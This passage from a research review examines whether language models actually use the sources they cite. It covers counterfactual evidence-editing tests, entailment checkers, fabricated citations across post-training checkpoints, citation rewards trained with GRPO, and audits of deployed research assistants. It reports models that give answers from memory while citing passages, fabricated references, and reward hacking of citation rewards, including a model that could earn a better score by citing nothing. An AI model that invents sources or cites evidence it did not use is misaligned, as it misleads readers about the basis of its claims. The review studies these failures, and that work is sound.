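2. It replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. The model answers the question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it gives the original one, the claim counts as coming from memory. Most other cases are left out as undecided.

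When the passages said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of the passages. When they said that the first iPhone came out in 1967, it answered June 29, 1967. The second answer is wrong, but it shows that the model took the year from the passages.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
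|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

Models with at least 3 billion parameters cited sources for 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether the model used the source. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally relied on memory more often, perhaps because they store more information.

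The rates depend heavily on how the evidence is edited. Qwen2.5-7B answered 4.6% of claims from memory when the program moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects a passage dating the iPhone to 1967 may be showing good judgment, so the smallest change probably gives the fairest estimate. An earlier version of the test left the titles unedited, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Fixing this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

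In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the false number from the edited passage and the number from its memory, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Flagging the conflict this way is arguably the best response for a fact-checker, but the test has no separate category for it.

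### Why entailment checks can't find the problem

Editing passages and running the model again is slow. The usual candidate for a faster check is a natural language inference model, also called an entailment model. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support scores from such a model could identify the claims that came from memory. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a check ranks a random memory claim as more suspicious than a random passage claim, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their main entailment model scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three alternatives were not reliably better.

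Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, because a passage chosen to agree with an answer will also support it. The argument is sound for ordinary use, where even a perfect entailment model would fail to detect the problem.

The argument doesn't explain the experiment, though, because the program had replaced the relevant number in the passages, so they contradicted the memory claims. None of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its memory claims contained the number it gave, compared with 96.5% of those it cited for passage claims. A good entailment model should have detected this mismatch, but this one gave memory claims a higher average support score than passage claims (0.329 against 0.214). It apparently missed a wrong year in an otherwise matching passage. Rewards that use entailment models to judge support could make the same mistake.

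A better test runs the finished answer through the model twice, once with the passages and once without, and measures how much the passages change the model's uncertainty about the disputed number. If the model was already sure of 1037 without them, the answer is more likely to have come from memory. This signal had an average AUROC of 0.79. Removing one passage at a time was less informative, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67, partly because the other passages often contain the same fact.

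Even the better signal measures what a model learned in training, which can differ from what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them. The average score of 0.79 also depends on telling the checker which number to examine. When the checker had to scan every number in the answer, the score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

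Whether to warn readers about suspicious claims depends on how many warnings would be right. If missing a memory claim is c times as costly as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile only when

share of warnings that are correct > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If a missed claim and a false warning are equally harmful, warnings reduce total harm only when more than half of them are correct, and the best model reached 45%. If a missed claim is three times as harmful, the threshold drops to 25%. Under that weighting, warnings reduced total harm by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but did not reduce it for Qwen2.5-7B. The signal might help where missed claims are especially harmful, but it isn't accurate enough for general use.

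### Removing the evidence that a verifier cites

The planting and substitution experiments used question answering. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* tests claim verifiers by removing the sentences they cite and asking for a new verdict, for up to four rounds. Once the supporting sentences are gone, the verifier should answer "not enough information" (NEI). A Llama model cited one sentence for the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". After that sentence was removed, the model kept its verdict and cited another one.

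The main score is

sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal ÷ accuracy before it)

Sensitivity equals 100% if the verifier abandons every correct verdict and 0% if its accuracy doesn't change. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on gold verdicts and gold evidence raised its accuracy on *FEVER* from 83.1% to 96.2% but lowered its sensitivity from 43.8% to 10.8%. This training seems to have made the model depend less on the evidence.

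Another explanation is that the model had stopped using the NEI label. The training data excluded NEI claims, so every example ended in SUPPORT or REFUTE. The method that restored sensitivity trained the model to answer NEI when a claim's evidence was removed, so it also reintroduced the label. Editing the evidence to contradict the claim would avoid this problem, because the right verdict would change from SUPPORT to REFUTE, and the training covers both labels.

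### Why the rates aren't comparable

These tests count different failures among different sets of cases, and each has a way for an unsound model to do well.

| Test | Sign of a problem | Cases that count | Unsound model that would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label swap | The verdict changes | Claims with a confidence of at least 0.7 in either run | One that answers from memory and ignores the evidence |
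| Planting | The citation moves to the altered passage | Sentences with one citation, in the required format | One that always cites the first passage |
| Value substitution | The answer stays the same | Answers with a replaceable number and a clear outcome | One that copies numbers from the passages but cites at random |
| Evidence removal | The verdict stays the same | Supported and refuted claims | One that decides from memory but needs a matching sentence before it commits |

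Qwen2.5-7B's 14.0% on the planting test is the share of cited sentences whose citation moved, and its 8.2% on value substitution is the share of decided claims whose number didn't change. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the model's citations are less reliable than its answers. They also shouldn't be added together, because the same answer could fail both tests.

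Even results from the same kind of test can be hard to compare. Wallat and colleagues' 57% and the reproduction's 14.0% both come from Natural Questions and from passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. But the two studies used different models and citation formats. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers that repeated the original statement, while the reproduction included the others too. None of the rates measures how often a model doesn't use the source it cites in ordinary work, because every test alters the evidence first.

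### Training with and without an evidence reward

Researchers could test whether an evidence reward makes a verifier rely on its evidence by training the same model with and without the reward, then altering the evidence and comparing how the two versions respond. No one seems to have published such an experiment for claim verification. When He and colleagues removed the evidence term and the gate from Veri-R1's reward, they measured how well the citations matched the gold evidence, but they didn't alter the evidence to see whether the verdict changed.

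The closest comparison is in question answering. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by GRPO with several rewards. One scored only the answer, and another added a half-weight score for the overlap between cited and gold passages. They then gave the model prompts containing false versions of 1,089 facts it already knew and measured how often it followed the prompt, excluding responses that matched neither the true nor the false version.

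| Training | Followed the prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| GRPO, answer only | 56.9% |
| GRPO, answer and citations | 56.3% |
| GRPO, answer, citations and use of context | 57.7% |
| GRPO, reward for following a false context | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning, mostly on false contexts | 62.0% |
| DPO on preferred and rejected answers | 64.6% |

The citation reward made no visible difference. This is only weak evidence against such rewards, because the model was small and was trained with the citation reward only once. The training questions also came with true evidence, so a model that answered from memory and cited the right passage could earn full reward. Training on conflicts between memory and evidence helped in fine-tuning but did little in GRPO, even with a reward for giving the answer in the prompt.

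One reason may be that GRPO had little to learn from. On 61% of the ordinary training questions, all the rollouts earned the same reward, which produced no advantage. Gupta and Gupta tried fine-tuning the model briefly before GRPO so that it would give the prompt's answer more often, but the share of questions with identical rewards hardly changed and GRPO added only 0.1 points. They conclude only that these versions of reinforcement learning didn't make models follow evidence, not that reinforcement learning can't.

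The intervention can also be part of the reward. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes a method that compares an agent's next step with and without the retrieved text visible, and combines the result with the outcome reward. The method needs no extra rollout or judge model. It measures whether the text affects what the agent writes, which a comparison with a gold list does not. But it could encourage copying, because a sentence quoted from a passage becomes much more probable when the passage is visible, even if the agent had already decided on its answer.

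## Fabricated citations in released models

Invented identifiers like Shelley-94 are easy to catch, but there is no complete list to check when a model freely cites papers, court cases or web pages. Someone has to look for the source, and failing to find it doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

### Looking up a source

Naboulsi checked 40,840 free citations for a preregistered study, whose hypotheses and analysis were fixed before any model was queried. The procedure began with searches of five databases of papers and court cases. On a pilot sample of 50 citations, these searches agreed with hand-assigned labels only 46% of the time, partly because databases miss real works. Adding a judge model that could search the web raised agreement to 96%, but 88% of the sample was real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 citations from the main study, the full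 procedure was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "real".

Researchers who count fabricated citations need a rule for those that only partly match a real work. Naboulsi counted a citation to a real paper with the wrong year as real, but counted a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no work has that title and those authors.

A dead web link isn't necessarily fabricated, since it may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't. The archive is incomplete, so this rule can label a link to a real page as hallucinated.

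### Before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, usually by training it first to imitate example answers and then on preferences between answers, sometimes with reinforcement learning as well. Naboulsi hypothesized that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, and so teaches models to invent sources. The usual explanation is that models invent sources simply because they don't know the real ones.

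The study compared twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three open model series with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each series supplied its base model, two intermediate stages and the final release. The models answered 900 questions from memory, without a search tool. The questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine, with 100 questions in each field about well-known sources, 100 about obscure ones and 100 about sources that don't exist.

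On questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Adding three more checkpoints changed these estimates to 8.1% and 44.8%.

Across all the questions, base models cited something in only about 15% of their answers, compared with about 80% for the final releases. An answer without citations counted as free of fabrication, so the low starting figure doesn't show that base models cited accurately, and part of the rise comes from models including citations in more of their answers.

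Most of the rise had also happened by the end of imitation training, which involves no reward, so the timing counts somewhat against an explanation based on rewards. After imitation training, the odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models. They reached 17 times after preference training and stayed there. However, whoever chose the example answers for imitation training may have preferred ones that looked well sourced.

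### Asking for citations

Naboulsi also gave each checkpoint the same questions with different instructions. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation, across all three kinds of source.

| Checkpoints | No extra instruction | Asked for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

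The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Asking for citations might simply have produced longer answers with more room for mistakes, so another prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Among post-trained models, the share of answers with fabrication was 28 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for length.

The drop among base models is less informative, because they mostly stopped citing when asked for citations. It also didn't occur in Qwen2.5-72B, a base model added later, which fabricated citations in 47.8% of its answers without the request and 71.7% with it. The gap between base and post-trained models was still 41.5 points across all fifteen checkpoints.

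Naboulsi then tested whether a careless evaluator would favor the post-trained answers. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on two of the model series, using only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author and journal names looked. On the third series, it scored the final release's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. The scorer was therefore favoring quantity, and the test doesn't show that convincing details would raise an answer's score. The test shows what a crude reward could encourage, but this scorer wasn't used to train any of the models, so the result doesn't show what their actual rewards encouraged.

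### The case against reward hacking

The study's main prediction failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most for obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. If models only lacked knowledge, they should treat obscure and non-existent sources alike, since they can't produce a real citation for either.

With twelve checkpoints, each training stage raised the odds of fabrication 9% more for obscure sources than for well-known ones (95% confidence interval, 2% less to 21% more). With fifteen, the estimate was 7% less (14% less to 1% more). The larger set had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size at the usual significance threshold, but only 69% at the stricter threshold the plan required for multiple tests. This is fairly good evidence that the predicted pattern isn't there.

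A defender of the hypothesis could plausibly reply that a reward for citing sources, real or not, would encourage fabrication on every kind of question, which would fit the broad increase Naboulsi found. But if the hypothesis fits either result, neither result supports it much.

Instruction-following explains the effect of the prompt at least as well as reward hacking does. A post-trained model that is asked for two citations tries to supply two, whether or not it knows any. Base models often don't follow instructions, which would explain why the prompt didn't have this effect on most of them. The length control separates the effect of requesting citations from the effect of requesting length, but it doesn't separate instruction-following from reward hacking. The two explanations overlap, since post-training rewards models for doing what they are asked. If graders gave credit for complying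 and never checked the sources, fabricating citations to comply would itself be a form of reward hacking.

The measurements have problems too. Naboulsi labelled all the validation data alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. In the sample of 150 citations, the procedure caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated really were. The judge became stricter partway through the study, and the share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

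In a hand check of 20 citations that the databases had accepted as real, only 12 were labelled correctly, so Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 similar citations. This correction increased the main result from a 33.5-point difference to a 47.8-point difference. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size is much less certain.

The most important limitation is that Naboulsi compared existing checkpoints and never changed a reward. Successive checkpoints differ in training examples and methods as well as in any reward, so the study can't show which of these caused the increase. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven.

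### Allowing only retrieved papers

One way to prevent invented references is to have the model select papers instead of writing references itself. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the paper that should be cited at a gap in a scientific text. The model can search the Semantic Scholar database, inspect results and choose a paper in at most five actions. It can choose only a paper that it has retrieved, so it can't submit one that doesn't exist.

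The reward is 1 if the model chooses the paper that the original author cited and 0 otherwise. GRPO training on 350 examples raised accuracy on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of the examples, up from 58.6%. When it did, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%.

This training improved agreement with the original author's citations. It didn't reduce fabrication, because the untrained model worked under the same restriction and couldn't invent a paper either. As with gold evidence in claim verification, the model gets no reward for choosing an equally good paper that the author didn't cite. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the chosen paper supports the text, which Choi and colleagues leave to a separate verification step. They didn't compare GRPO with training the model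 to imitate successful searches, so that simpler method might have worked as well.

### Rewarding references that exist

A Stanford student project took the other approach and rewarded a model for recalling real references from memory. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, coursework for a class on reinforcement learning, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward was

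reward = (real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references got −1. DR Tulu's reward also paid for citations that exist, but its agent could search for sources.

On 40 medical questions with four answers each, the share of references the program couldn't verify fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of verified references rose from 168 to 287, while the number of references per answer barely changed. Results improved on 30 of the 40 questions.

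The fall to 76.7% probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions. By the end of training, the rate was back up to 79.7%. Each setup was trained only once. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that wasn't trained with this reward had a lower rate, 68.5%, so using a larger model helped more than the reward did.

Some of the improvement may also come from the model including fewer DOIs, which are permanent identifiers for publications. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal says the program rejects a reference if its DOI leads to a different paper, even if the title and authors are real, so the same reference could pass without the DOI. Leaving out a wrong DOI removes a real error, but it doesn't replace an invented paper with a real one.

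The model could also have exploited the reward by citing nothing. Ignoring the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer scores above −1 only when more than a third of its references are real. Before training, about 15% were real and the average reward was −1.56. Even at the best checkpoint, the average was −1.31, still lower than the model would have scored without references. It kept citing, presumably because it rarely produced answers without references for GRPO to reinforce. A model that trained for longer, or that left out references more often, might learn to stop citing.

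Some of the trained model's references were also less relevant. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. If the reward depends only on whether a cited paper exists, a well-known paper is more likely to earn it.

### Citations in deployed research assistants

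Most people now get citations from products that search the web, so fabrication from memory is only part of the problem. Rao and colleagues measured whether the links exist. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in their own research agent and also checked whether the linked pages support the answers. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closest to ordinary use in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They analyzed conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the companies' APIs.

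| Study | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 3–13% of links dead and never archived | Not measured |
| Onweller and colleagues, leading commercial models | At least 94% of links worked | Yes for 39–77% of cited claims |
| Amani and colleagues | 1–2% of links classed as hallucinated | 30–46% of all claims supported by the citation attached to them |

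The support figures aren't comparable. Amani and colleagues reported support as a share of all claims, including those without a citation. Some of the remaining claims had support from another citation in the same answer, and in the three products where the team measured this, 14% to 53% had support only from search results that the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything retrieved. Onweller and colleagues counted only cited claims, but they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. That probably lowers their figures, because the citation may apply only to the last sentence. Both teams relied on judge models.

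In products that search, citing sources that don't support the claim seems to be a much bigger problem than citing sources that don't exist. A working link is weak evidence that the claim beside it is right. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages, so checking only that sources exist or are relevant would have missed the decline.

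The rates of hallucinated links also call for caution, since the true rate of invention may be lower than 1–2%. Amani and colleagues used Rao and colleagues' categories and found "hallucinated" links even among those that came from search results, which a model can't have invented. Some of these pages had probably existed and disappeared without being archived.

Rao and colleagues report that research agents, which run many searches to write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the study tested only two agents. Google's hallucinated 13.3% of its links and supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' total, while OpenAI's hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The result is therefore better evidence about Google's 2025 product than about research agents in general.

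Dead links are also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%, not counting the 10–20% of links the tool couldn't classify. In an earlier test, the smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, so access to a checker isn't enough by itself.

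### Why the products can't settle the cause

These measurements show how often citations fail in use, which a training experiment on a small model can't show. They are much less useful for explaining why citations fail, because outside researchers can't see the rewards or retrieval systems behind the products. Two assistants can differ in their training, search engine and company instructions at the same time.

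Some of these other causes matter. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 of 1,000 prompts, down from 634, with no change to its training. Changes like this can affect which claims have any sources.

Citation errors also depend on how a system passes information between its parts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced these errors through three open-source research systems in which several agents search, take notes and write. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source it had been given. Telling this agent not to use uncited information, and giving it the original passages instead of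 another agent's notes, raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about 5% without any training.

Goyal's project used a reward aimed at fabrication, but it compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Its results therefore suggest that rewarding real references can reduce fabrication, but they don't show whether fabrication increases when a reward ignores whether references exist. Testing that would take at least two training runs from the same base model, one with a reward based only on the number of citations and one with a reward that also depends on whether the cited references exist.
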